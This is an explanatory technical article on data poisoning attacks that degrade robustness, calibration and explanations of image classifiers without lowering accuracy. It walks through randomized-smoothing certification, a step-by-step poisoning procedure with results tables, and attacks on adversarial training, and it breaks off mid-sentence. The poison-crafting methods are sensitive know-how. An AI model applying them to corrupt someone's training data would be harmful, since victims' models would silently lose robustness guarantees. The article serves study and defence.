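# Data poisoning that targets robustness, calibration and explanations instead of accuracy

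## Poisoning, accuracy and the properties accuracy does not measure

Data poisoning means altering the data used to train, calibrate or explain a machine-learning model so that the result serves the attacker. Most poisoning attacks aim to make the model's answers wrong. A smaller group leaves the answers largely correct but damages something else users depend on, such as the model's robustness, calibration or explanations.

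Suppose a company is choosing between two image classifiers that agree on the label of each of 10,000 test photographs, and 9,500 of those labels are correct. The company cannot tell the classifiers apart by test accuracy, but they may differ in other ways. If a photograph's pixels are changed too slightly for a person to notice, the second classifier might change its label while the first does not. The second might also report 99% confidence in every label, although only 95% of its labels are correct. Or its heat maps, which should show the parts of a picture that each prediction was based on, might highlight an empty corner whatever the picture contains.

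Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model labels correctly. Secondary properties are the other properties that users rely on, such as robustness, calibration and faithful explanations. Robustness is how far an input can move before the model's label changes. Calibration is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. An explanation is faithful if it shows what drove the prediction. Research on defences has mostly not examined these properties. For example, *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) follows earlier evaluations in judging a repaired model chiefly by its clean accuracy and by how often the planted attack still works.

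Two classifiers can have almost the same accuracy and differ almost completely in robustness. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) analyses a two-class problem in which each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. The strong feature follows a normal distribution centred on $y$, each weak feature follows one centred on $\eta y$ with $\eta$ much smaller than 1, and all have standard deviation $\sigma$. One classifier adds up every feature, giving each weak one the small weight $\eta$. A second uses the strong feature alone. With $\eta = 0.05$, $\sigma = 0.3$ and 1,200 weak features, the first classifier is practically never wrong on unperturbed inputs and the second is right 99.96% of the time, so they disagree on about four inputs in 10,000. If an adversary can move every feature by up to 0.1,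 the paper's formulas give an accuracy of 99.87% for the second classifier and at most 0.04% for the first. When $y = +1$, the adversary can lower the strong feature's mean only from 1 to 0.9, but can lower each weak feature's mean from 0.05 to −0.05, and the 1,200 weak features together outweigh the strong one.

In this example, ordinary training, which minimizes error on unperturbed inputs, produces the brittle classifier without any poisoning. The example shows how far an attacker could reduce robustness without reducing accuracy. Tao and colleagues then alter the training data so that training for robustness also produces the brittle classifier.

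### The usual goals of poisoning

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by the errors they cause. Indiscriminate attacks raise the error rate on test data in general. In an example from *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), an attacker sends spam full of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on it starts to mistake legitimate mail for spam. The US standards agency NIST (2025) observes that anyone who monitors accuracy and similar metrics will usually detect such attacks, because those metrics drop sharply.

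Targeted attacks cause errors on only a few inputs that the attacker has picked in advance. For example, the model might label one particular photograph of a parrot as a dog but still label other birds correctly. A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A street-sign classifier might read stop signs correctly until one carries a certain sticker. Both kinds of attack leave clean accuracy nearly unchanged, so an accuracy test misses them. They usually still produce a wrong label, whereas an attack on a secondary property need not produce one on any unperturbed input. A backdoor can also target a secondary property, for instance by changing the explanation of a prediction when the trigger appears without changing the label.

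Many of these attacks use clean-label poison: slightly altered training examples that keep their correct labels and look normal to a person. NIST considers this restriction realistic because attackers often control the examples but not the labelling. For instance, an attacker can submit a malicious file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software will label it. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training sets, points out that clean-label poison also survives inspections that would immediately expose a false label. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) limited additive changes to 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, but also allowed a slight shift of colour. Some papers define clean-label attacks more narrowly. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) also requires them to use no trigger, aim at one predefined target and preserve the model's general performance. Under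 the broader definition, the poison may serve any purpose, including damaging robustness or calibration.

### The attacker's problem in general form

Attacks with very different goals share one mathematical template. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the victim's model, $L$ for the loss that the victim minimizes in training, and $\delta_i$ for the change the attacker makes to the $i$-th poisoned example. The attacker solves

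$$\min_{\delta}\; J(\theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} L\big(D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}}(\delta);\, \theta\big), \qquad \|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i.$$

$J$ measures whatever the attacker wants to reduce in the finished model. Under the first constraint, the victim trains on the combined data in their own way. The second keeps each change below a limit $\epsilon$, so that a person looking at the examples sees nothing odd. Researchers call this bilevel optimization because the attacker chooses data at the outer level, knowing that the victim will train on it at the inner level.

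Attacks differ only in $J$, which *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) defines as a function of the final trained model. For general failure, $J$ is the negative of the loss on clean data. For a targeted attack, Cinà and colleagues add two losses, one that is low when the model labels clean data correctly and one that is low when the chosen targets receive the wrong label. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) use the average certified radius, the distance around an input within which the label provably cannot change. Similar attacks target privacy, fairness between groups, or the time and energy that each prediction takes. In *Truth Serum*, for example, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) poisoned less than 0.1% of a training set to make a model leak more about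 other people's records.

The template protects clean accuracy only if the attacker includes it in $J$. Mehra and colleagues' objective has no such term, and their poisoned models labeled fewer images of the attacked class correctly. Whether accuracy stayed intact must therefore be checked for each attack, because it can't be inferred from the attack's stated aim.

### Why the problem is hard, and how attackers get around it

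To learn whether a change to one pixel helps, the attacker would have to fully train the victim's model and measure $J$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, and 500 such images contain about 1.5 million. Trial and error is infeasible at that scale, so the attacker needs a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each value, for all the values at once.

The exact gradient follows from the chain rule:

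$$\frac{dJ}{d\delta} = -\,\nabla^2_{\delta\theta} L \,\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} L\big)^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta J.$$

Read from right to left, the expression starts with how $J$ responds to the parameters and ends with how the parameters respond to the poisoned data. The middle factor, the inverse of the Hessian, is hard to compute. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives with one entry for each pair of parameters, so a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) describes direct inversion as impractical even for problems of moderate size. Early attacks avoided this difficulty by targeting simple models, such as support vector machines, whose training problem has an exact solution.

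Attackers use approximate methods to poison deep networks. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) traces these methods from back-gradient descent to gradient alignment. Muñoz-González and colleagues introduced back-gradient descent in 2017. It runs a limited number of training steps and then differentiates backwards through them. It worked on simple models but failed on deep ones, and its inventors concluded that neural networks resist poisoning better than other learning algorithms do.

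Huang and colleagues overturned that conclusion three years later by looking ahead only two steps. Their method starts with a partly trained network with parameters $\theta_0$ and the current poison images $X_p$. It takes two ordinary training steps on the clean and poisoned data, reaching $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and evaluates the attacker's loss at $\theta_2$. It then changes the poison pixels in the direction that would have reduced this loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats the cycle 60 times. Looking ahead through the full training run would have required about 100,000 steps. The short look-ahead works for two reasons, which Huang and colleagues take from earlier theory. Under mild conditions, most of the gradient's information lies in the first few steps, and numerical errors build up with every further step.

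The attacker also cannot know the random starting weights of the victim's network or the order in which it will process the data. Poison tuned to one stand-in network fitted that network too closely and didn't work on others. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged over 24 networks at different stages of training, restarting each from new random weights when its training ended. Producing 500 poison images took about six hours on a graphics processor.

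Other methods simplify the computation further. *Witches' Brew* (2020) adjusts the poison until the training gradient it produces points in the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's loss, so that each ordinary training step also advances the attack. Goldblum and colleagues credit it with the first targeted poisoning of a network trained from scratch on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs. Mehra and colleagues avoid inverting the Hessian by solving the corresponding system of linear equations approximately, but they still found that ImageNet required too much computation. Tao and colleagues train one model in advance and perturb each image against it, without simulating the victim's training.

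None of these shortcuts is sure to find the most harmful poison, so a small measured effect is weak evidence of safety, as the early conclusion about neural networks showed. A large effect is still good evidence of what an attacker with the same access could do.

### Where the poisoned data enters

The template assumes that the attacker poisons the training set. This changes the model itself, so any of its properties may change, including clean accuracy.

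A developer may also hold back a smaller batch of labelled examples, the calibration set, and use it after training to set the model's stated confidence. In conformal prediction, the developer uses this batch to choose a threshold, and the system outputs every label that passes it. The resulting prediction set is built to contain the true label with a chosen probability. Scholten and Günnemann (2024) find in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* that these sets can change significantly when attackers manipulate both training and calibration data. An attacker who reaches only the calibration set does not change the trained classifier, so its top-scoring label for each input stays the same, but the set around that label grows or shrinks.

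The last point of entry is the background data, the dataset over which an explanation method averages the model's outputs. For example, a lending model might approve everyone under 60 and approve older applicants only if they earn more than 50,000 a year. A common way to show the effect of age is to take a sample of applicants, set everyone's age to 30, average the model's decisions, and repeat for each other age. If half the sample earns less than 50,000, the curve of approval rate by age falls from 100% to 50% at age 60. If an attacker has filled the sample with high earners, the curve stays at 100% and age appears to have no effect. The model is the same in both cases, so its accuracy is unchanged and no test of its predictions would detect the manipulation.

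Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, use different notation for two ways of producing a false explanation, both of which are called data poisoning. Let $f$ be the model, $g$ the explanation and $X$ the data. Poisoning the data used to compute the explanation gives $g(f, X) \neq g(f, X')$, with the same $f$ on both sides. Poisoning the training data changes the model from $f_\theta$ to $f_{\theta'}$, which in turn changes the explanation.

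### Who the attacker is

An outsider who contributes data has the least power. Goldblum and colleagues describe attackers who put corrupted material on the web for automated collectors to pick up, and others who send it directly to a service that gathers user submissions. A victim with careful, well-tested training code may still have no way to check a huge external dataset by hand. Even an attacker with modest resources can gain some influence. *SAGE* cites a finding that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset such as LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of 400 million images, by buying expired web domains that the dataset pointed to.

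A supplier who trains or fine-tunes the model for someone else has far more control. The supplier can alter any part of the data or set the parameters directly, which NIST classes separately as model poisoning. The customer's acceptance test constrains the supplier. Cinà and colleagues note that the customer can measure accuracy on a separate validation set, so a model with a raised error rate would not pass. They conclude that a supplier who wants to do general harm must do something other than raise classification error, and cite an attack that slows predictions down. Secondary properties are an obvious target for such a supplier.

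The attacker may also be the model's owner, and the victim may be an auditor, regulator or court that relies on the owner's evidence. The owner can choose the sample on which the auditor computes an explanation, or build a model that behaves well under inspection. Researchers call this fairwashing when the aim is to make a discriminatory model look fair. The owner does not need to make changes to training images imperceptible, because nobody else may ever see the images.

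Much of the literature on poisoning assumes that the attacker supplies the model or owns the training data. Baniecki and Biecek list ten common attacks on explanations and fairness metrics, and four of them substitute a different model or explanation, which a contributor of training data cannot do. They add that work on backdoors generally assumes access to the model, for example through outsourced training. Some attacks that change only the data require control over much of it. Tao and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker controls the whole training set, and defend this with the case of an organization that publishes its own data but wants to stop competitors from building robust models with it. This assumption is plausible for a publisher but not for an outsider. Cinà and colleagues call control over a large share of the training data a very demanding assumption, since such data often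 comes from many contributors. An effect that appears when the attacker perturbs every training image may shrink or vanish when the attacker controls only 0.01% of them.

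## Shrinking certified robustness under randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one whose label provably stays the same within a known distance of each input, called the certified radius. Mehra and colleagues set out to reduce this radius. The guarantee is useful only if the underlying model classifies noisy images well, which it learns to do from its training data, so an attacker who poisons that data can weaken the guarantee.

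### How smoothing produces a certified radius

Let $f$ be a trained classifier, called the base classifier, and $x$ an image. The system makes many copies of $x$, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy, runs $f$ on all of them and returns the most frequent label. This procedure defines a new classifier $g$, the smoothed classifier:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

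Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label on noisy copies and $p_B$ the probability of the second most common. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ gives the same label to every image within a distance

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

of $x$. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share $p$ of the curve to its left, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$.

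*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a short derivation of $r$. If the input moves by a distance $d$, then $\Phi^{-1}$ of any label's probability changes by at most $d/\sigma$. In the worst case the leading label loses $d/\sigma$ and the runner-up gains the same amount, so the gap between them shrinks by $2d/\sigma$. The label cannot change while $2d/\sigma$ is smaller than the original gap, and setting the two equal and solving for $d$ gives $r$. The proof requires no assumptions about how $f$ works, so it holds for a neural network of any size.

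With only two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the formula reduces to $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma = 0.25$ and $f$ labels 99% of an image's noisy copies correctly, the radius is about 0.58. For an image where $f$ labels only 60% of the copies correctly, the radius is about 0.06. The smoothed classifier labels both images correctly, so they count equally towards accuracy, although the first radius is about nine times as large as the second. An attacker who could turn images of the first kind into images of the second would reduce robustness without causing any errors.

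In practice nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues run $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the leading label and on 100,000 more to estimate how often it occurs. They replace $p_A$ with a lower bound that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, and $p_B$ with one minus that bound. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Even when every copy gets the same label, this number of samples cannot certify a radius above about $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 at $\sigma = 0.25$. Certification is also slow. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on faster ways of estimating the radius, puts the time for 50,000 ImageNet images at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

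A network trained only on clean images often mislabels copies with heavy noise added. When Mehra and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, its average certified radius on pictures of ships was close to zero. Training the same network on noisy images raised the radius to about 0.5.

### The attack step by step

The attacker in this work alters the training images of one target class, but not their labels, to reduce the average certified radius on clean test images of that class. An image counts as zero in this average if the procedure misclassifies it or abstains.

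Mehra and colleagues first made poison against standard training. It cut accuracy on ships from 92.7% to 0.4% under that training, but only from 88.8% to 88.4% when the victim trained on noisy images. The attacker therefore has to simulate the robust training the victim will use. In the bilevel template, this training is the inner problem, and the outer objective $J$ is the average certified radius on held-out images of the target class.

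The certified radius has no usable gradient, because it depends on a count of labels and a tiny change to the network usually leaves the count unchanged. Mehra and colleagues use a substitute from Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, who average the probabilities that the network outputs instead of counting its labels:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_\eta\, z^{y}(x+\eta)\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\max_{y' \neq y}\mathbb{E}_\eta\, z^{y'}(x+\eta)\big)\Big].$$

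Here $z^{y}$ is the probability the network gives the correct label $y$. If that probability falls from 0.90 to 0.89 on one noisy copy, the count stays the same but this soft radius shrinks slightly, so the attacker can tell which pixel changes help. The soft radius approaches the original radius as sharpening pushes the network's probabilities towards 0 and 1.

The attack then runs as follows:

1. Copy the clean training images of the target class to serve as the initial poison.
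2. Draw a batch of training data and a batch of held-out images from the target class. For CIFAR-10, the training batch has 200 images, 20 of them poisoned.
3. Train a stand-in network on the training batch for ten steps, using the victim's method.
4. Add noise to the held-out images and average the soft radii of those that the network labels correctly, counting the others as zero.
5. Estimate how this average depends on each poison pixel, using ten steps of an approximate solver in place of the inverse Hessian.
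6. Move the pixels in the direction that lowers the average, trim any change above the limit, and return to step 2.

The attacker makes 50 passes and, like Huang and colleagues, restarts the network from new random weights from time to time.

Only the training loss in step 3 changes from one victim to another. Mehra and colleagues attack three methods. The simplest is Gaussian augmentation, in which the victim adds noise to each training image and minimizes the usual classification loss. MACER adds a second term that rewards a large radius directly. For an image with correct label $y$, its loss is

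$$-\log \hat z^{y}(x) + \frac{\lambda\sigma}{2}\max\{\gamma - \hat\xi(x,y),\, 0\},$$

where $\hat z^{y}$ is the average probability of the correct label over a few noisy copies and $\hat\xi$ is the gap inside the square brackets of the soft radius. The second term applies only to correctly labelled images, and it vanishes once the gap reaches $\gamma$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight robustness gets relative to accuracy. A victim using MACER thus enlarges on the training images the same quantity that the attacker is trying to shrink on the held-out ones.

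The third method, Salman and colleagues' SmoothAdv, is a form of adversarial training. For each training image, the victim searches for the nearby version on which the smoothed classifier does worst, adds noise to it and trains on the result. Simulating that search inside the attack would add a third level of optimization. Mehra and colleagues avoided this by computing the adversarial images first, treating them as fixed data for one training step, then recomputing them. They also gave the victim a light version of SmoothAdv, with two search steps and one noisy copy per image, whereas Salman and colleagues tried up to ten steps and eight copies. The results may therefore overstate how vulnerable the full method is.

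### Why the boundary moves towards the target class

Mehra and colleagues solve the problem exactly for a linear classifier on one-dimensional data. The two classes have equally many training points, and the victim fits the classifier by least squares, which puts the threshold halfway between the two class means. Smoothing does not change a linear classifier, and a point's certified radius is its distance to the threshold.

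Suppose the positive class has its mean at +1 and the negative class at −1. The threshold is the midpoint, 0, and a negative test point at −1 has a radius of 1. The attacker shifts every negative training point left by 0.2. Their mean becomes −1.2, and the threshold moves to (1 − 1.2)/2 = −0.1. The threshold is now closer to the clean negative test points, which have not moved, so the radius at −1 falls to 0.9.

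By the theorem, this attack is the best possible whenever the perturbation limit is smaller than the distance between the class means (2 in this example). A larger limit allows a second local optimum, in which the attacker pushes the negative training points right, past the positive class. The classifier then swaps the sides it assigns to the two classes and mislabels most clean negative points, which makes this an ordinary attack on accuracy.

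The first solution changes only the labels of points between −0.1 and 0, so accuracy hardly changes if few clean points lie there. The radius of a positive point at +1 also grows from 1 to 1.1, so the average radius over both classes stays the same. Measuring robustness without separating the classes would show no damage.

A small simulation with two overlapping clouds of points produced the same pattern. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the average certified radius fell from 0.405 to 0.359, while the share of points with the right label and a positive radius fell from 90% to 88%. Because the clouds overlapped, some points were close enough to the threshold to cross it.

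The threshold depends only on the mean of the poisoned class, so the number of poisoned points matters as much as the size of each change. If the attacker shifts only a tenth of the negative points by 0.2, rather than all of them, the threshold moves by 0.01 instead of 0.1. This supports the earlier caution about attacks that assume control of much of the training data, although the calculation holds only for linear classifiers.

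### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mehra and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, mainly targeting the ship class in the first and the digit 8 in the second. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the attack could change each value by at most 0.03 for CIFAR-10, or about 8 levels out of 255, and 0.1 for MNIST. For every setting, they trained five networks from different random starting weights and certified 500 clean test images of the target class.

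The table gives the means over the five runs. Certified accuracy is the share of target-class images that are classified correctly with a radius above zero. The last column is the average radius divided by the certified accuracy, which estimates how far the radius fell among images that still had a certificate.

| Training method | Data and $\sigma$ | Average radius, clean → poisoned | Fall | Certified accuracy, clean → poisoned | Fall in radius among certified images |
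|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | MNIST, 0.25 | 0.896 → 0.325 | 64% | 98.9% → 72.0% | 50% |
| | MNIST, 0.50 | 1.481 → 0.733 | 51% | 99.2% → 90.7% | 46% |
| | MNIST, 0.75 | 1.549 → 0.698 | 55% | 98.5% → 84.9% | 48% |
| | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.521 → 0.059 | 89% | 85.8% → 26.8% | 64% |
| | CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.634 → 0.221 | 65% | 75.0% → 42.3% | 38% |
| MACER | MNIST, 0.25 | 0.915 → 0.431 | 53% | 99.6% → 79.8% | 41% |
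| | MNIST, 0.50 | 1.484 → 0.685 | 54% | 98.6% → 84.4% | 46% |
| | MNIST, 0.75 | 1.353 → 1.008 | 25% | 93.8% → 88.4% | 21% |
| | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.593 → 0.379 | 36% | 83.8% → 72.4% | 26% |
| | CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.759 → 0.521 | 31% | 72.9% → 65.2% | 23% |
| SmoothAdv | MNIST, 0.25 | 0.896 → 0.672 | 25% | 99.2% → 93.2% | 20% |
| | MNIST, 0.50 | 1.408 → 1.037 | 26% | 99.2% → 93.8% | 22% |
| | MNIST, 0.75 | 1.262 → 0.924 | 27% | 95.7% → 88.9% | 21% |
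| | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.504 → 0.271 | 46% | 78.8% → 55.8% | 24% |
| | CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.479 → 0.277 | 42% | 65.8% → 49.1% | 23% |

The largest effect was on ships under Gaussian augmentation at $\sigma = 0.25$, where the certified radius fell from 0.521 to 0.059. The original radius covers a change of two levels out of 255 in each of an image's 3,072 pixel values, but the poisoned network's radius is too small to cover even a one-level change in each. It was almost as low as the near-zero radius of a network trained without noise, so the poison had removed nearly all the benefit of robust training for this class.

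Mehra and colleagues summarize their result as a reduction of more than 30%, which holds in eleven of the fifteen settings. In the other four, all on MNIST, the reduction is 25% to 27%. These are MACER at $\sigma = 0.75$ and SmoothAdv at all three noise levels. Even these reductions are large compared with the gains from better training. Zhai and colleagues report that MACER raised the average radius on the whole CIFAR-10 test set from 0.416 to 0.556 at $\sigma = 0.25$, a gain of 0.14. With the same method and noise level, poisoning lowered the average radius for the ship class by 0.21.

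Mehra and colleagues tested whether any small change to the images would do the same harm by overlaying each target image with a faint picture from another class, within the same pixel limit. In most settings this changed the radius little. But with MACER on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.25$, the overlay alone lowered the radius from 0.593 to 0.486, half of the fall that the optimized poison caused, so the optimized attack is less impressive in that setting than its 36% reduction makes it look.

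A certified radius is only a lower bound on robustness, so a smaller one need not mean that the label is easier to change. Mehra and colleagues tested whether it was easier by searching for adversarial examples against the smoothed classifiers trained with Gaussian augmentation. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the average distance needed to change the label fell from 1.754 to 0.132 for ships and from 3.271 to 1.339 on MNIST. The boundary had moved closer to the clean images, as in the linear case, although part of the drop may come from images that the poisoned model already mislabelled.

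*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) also disputes the use of the average radius, showing that easy images dominate it because $\Phi^{-1}$ rises steeply near 1. At $\sigma = 0.25$, an image has a radius of 0.93 if the model labels 99.99% of its noisy copies correctly, but only 0.58 if the model labels 99% correctly. Some of the falls on MNIST, where the clean averages at this noise level are close to the 0.95 ceiling, could reflect changes of this size. In such cases the guarantee does shrink, but the model has become only slightly less reliable on noisy images. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of $p_A$, which would separate these cases from images close to the decision boundary.

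### How far accuracy stayed intact

The attack also caused models to misclassify more images from the target class, ships. Under Gaussian augmentation at $\sigma = 0.25$, certified accuracy on ships fell from 85.76% to 26.84%. Under MACER, it fell from 83.84% to 72.41%. These errors help the attacker because a misclassified image counts as having a certified radius of zero, the lowest possible.

Part of the fall in average radius therefore comes from lost accuracy. For ships under Gaussian augmentation, the share of certified images fell by 69% and the average radius of the remaining ones by 64%, so the two contributed about equally. The attack on the digit 8 at $\sigma = 0.5$ is closer to a pure attack on robustness, since certified accuracy fell from 99.2% to 90.7% while the average radius among certified images fell by almost half. The last column of the table probably understates the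 damage, because the images that lost certification likely had small radii to begin with.

Mehra and colleagues do not report overall accuracy for the poisoned models, but it would have changed much less, because the target is one class in ten. If the other nine classes of CIFAR-10 kept their accuracy, overall accuracy at $\sigma = 0.25$ would fall by about 5.9 percentage points under Gaussian augmentation, 2.3 under SmoothAdv and 1.1 under MACER. Under the same assumption, the falls on MNIST would range from about 0.5 to 2.7 points. A developer could easily overlook a fall of one point but would probably notice one of six.

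Certified accuracy can also be lower than clean accuracy. Suppose a network labels 45% of a picture's noisy copies as ship, 30% as truck and the rest as other things. The smoothed classifier correctly outputs "ship", but Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstains because fewer than half the copies get the leading label, and the picture counts as a failure. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a certificate using both $p_A$ and $p_B$ can still give a positive radius in such cases, which here would be about 0.05. Some of the ships that lost their certificates may therefore have kept their correct labels, and clean accuracy may have fallen less than the drop from 86% to 27% suggests.

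The certificates remain valid after poisoning. If a poisoned model has a certified radius of 0.059 at some image, its predicted label is constant within that distance. A victim who certifies the finished model on clean test images of each class will see the small radii, but needs to know roughly how large a clean model's radii would be to recognize them as damage. Guarantees that limit the effect of poisoned training data are a different kind of certificate.

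### What the attacker needs to know and control

The attacker does not need to know which of the three training methods the victim will use, because poison made against any one of them also reduced the radius under the other two. Poison made against Gaussian augmentation, the simplest method, transferred especially well. Poison made with a 20-layer network also worked on networks with 56 and 110 layers. When the victim used MACER with 16 noisy copies per image, poison prepared with only two copies still worked. All these tests used the same noise level $\sigma$ for the attack and the victim's training, so they do not show what happens if the attacker guesses $\sigma$ wrongly.

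Weight regularization, which penalizes large parameters during training, offered limited protection. Strong regularization made models trained without noise hard to poison, but cut their accuracy on the clean target class from 99% to 92%. Combined with Gaussian augmentation at $\sigma = 0.5$, it lowered the radius on MNIST from 1.48 to 0.85 even without poison, a larger loss than many of the attacks caused.

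Control over the data is the more demanding requirement. In the main experiments, poisoned images made up a tenth of every training batch, the same share as one class in ten. A dataset's supplier or owner could poison that much, but an outside contributor would usually control far less.

Mehra and colleagues also tried a smaller attack on single images. For each of five test pictures of birds, they poisoned the 500 most similar training pictures of birds, or 1% of CIFAR-10. They allowed pixel changes of 0.06, twice the limit in the main tests. The average certified radius of the five pictures fell from 0.63 to 0.26. This shows that poisoning 1% of the data can be enough to weaken the guarantee for a chosen input, but it doesn't show whether 1% is enough to weaken it for a whole class.

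### Larger datasets and newer methods

The evidence for this attack comes from images of 28 by 28 and 32 by 32 pixels. Mehra and colleagues did not attack ImageNet, and no published follow-up appears to have done so. Smoothing has been practical on ImageNet since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5.

Smoothing methods have also changed. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing as a practical way to avoid training the base classifier from scratch, and its own method fine-tunes a small part of an existing model. Mehra and colleagues tested only networks trained from scratch on the poisoned data. An attacker targeting these newer systems might have to poison the data used to train the denoiser or fine-tune the model. Those datasets may be smaller and easier to check, but each poisoned example would then make up a larger share of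 the data.

The closest related attack is a backdoor described by Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*. They added 1% more images to the training set, each with a small white square in one corner and a random label. The network learned no stable label for images with the square, so the certifier could not prove that its predictions on them were robust. They used handwritten digits and traffic signs, with certifiers that calculate bounds on a network's outputs instead of sampling noise.

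This attack preserved performance on clean images much better. In one MNIST test that used training designed for certification, clean accuracy stayed at 98.8%, and the share of clean images certified against pixel changes of 0.02 stayed at 97.2%. Among images with the white square, the certified share fell from 97.2% to 33.8%. Testing accuracy and robustness on clean data would not have detected the attack. However, the attacker must be able to add the trigger to inputs after deployment, and random labels are easier to spot than clean-label poison.

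Accuracy on triggered images fell to 8.8%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. An attacker who controls the training process can add a term to the loss that restores the correct labels. Lorenz and colleagues argue that this usually gains the attacker little, because the victim does not know the trigger and so cannot test the model on triggered images, and a victim who did obtain some would also measure robustness on them and notice the drop. When the certifier fails on an input, the system must fall back on something slower or less accurate, such as asking the driver of a self-driving car to take over or sending an app to a human reviewer. An attacker who causes this often enough can overload the reviewers or make the automated system useless.

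## Undoing the gains of adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a model on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model mislabel them. Unlike randomized smoothing, it does not prove that a label is stable, but Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, call it the most widely used defence against adversarial examples. Tao and colleagues found that small changes to the training images can cancel part of the benefit. Their poisoned model labels more clean images correctly than an unpoisoned one, but fewer images under attack.

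### Training on worst-case images

Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_d} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value, and $\epsilon_d$ is the defence budget, the largest change the victim trains against.

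The victim alternates between the two parts of the formula. First, the victim holds the network fixed and searches for the change to each image that raises the loss most. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, this search takes ten steps of 2/255 per pixel value and caps the change to each value at 8/255. The victim then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. The search starts again for the next batch because the network has changed.

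Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still labels correctly after a worst-case perturbation of bounded size. Researchers estimate it by searching for such perturbations on test images. A search can miss a perturbation that would have worked, so the estimate may be too high but not too low. PGD-20 runs a search of twenty steps, while AutoAttack combines several attacks and is more reliable.

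On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network with ordinary training had 94.23% accuracy on clean images and 0% under the PGD-20 attack with changes of up to 8/255. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 82.17% but raised accuracy under attack to 50.63%. The poison is meant to undo this gain in robustness.

The usual explanation for this tradeoff distinguishes robust features from brittle ones. A robust feature is tied so strongly to the label that a small perturbation cannot reverse what it indicates. Brittle features, called non-robust in the literature, are only weakly tied to the label, so a perturbation too small to see can reverse them. In a photograph of a ship, the outline of the hull might be robust and a faint pattern in the water brittle. Ordinary training uses brittle features because many of them together can predict the label very well. Adversarial training discourages this because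 its search for perturbations can reverse each of them and mislead the classifier. Clean accuracy falls because the classifier relies less on features that carried real information.

### A poison that makes the images easier

Most earlier attacks that perturb a whole training set aim to raise the error on clean test images. Tao and colleagues define a stability attack as one that aims to raise the error on perturbed test images:

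$$\max_{\|p_i\| \le \epsilon_a}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_P(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker adds $p_i$ to the $i$-th training image, within an attack budget $\epsilon_a$, and the victim then trains the model $f_P$. In the bilevel template, $J$ is the negative of the expression being maximized. The problem is harder than usual because a victim who uses adversarial training also solves a maximization at the inner level.

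Tao and colleagues don't solve it directly. They train one network in advance, the crafting model, and then perturb each training image to make that network more confident of the correct label:

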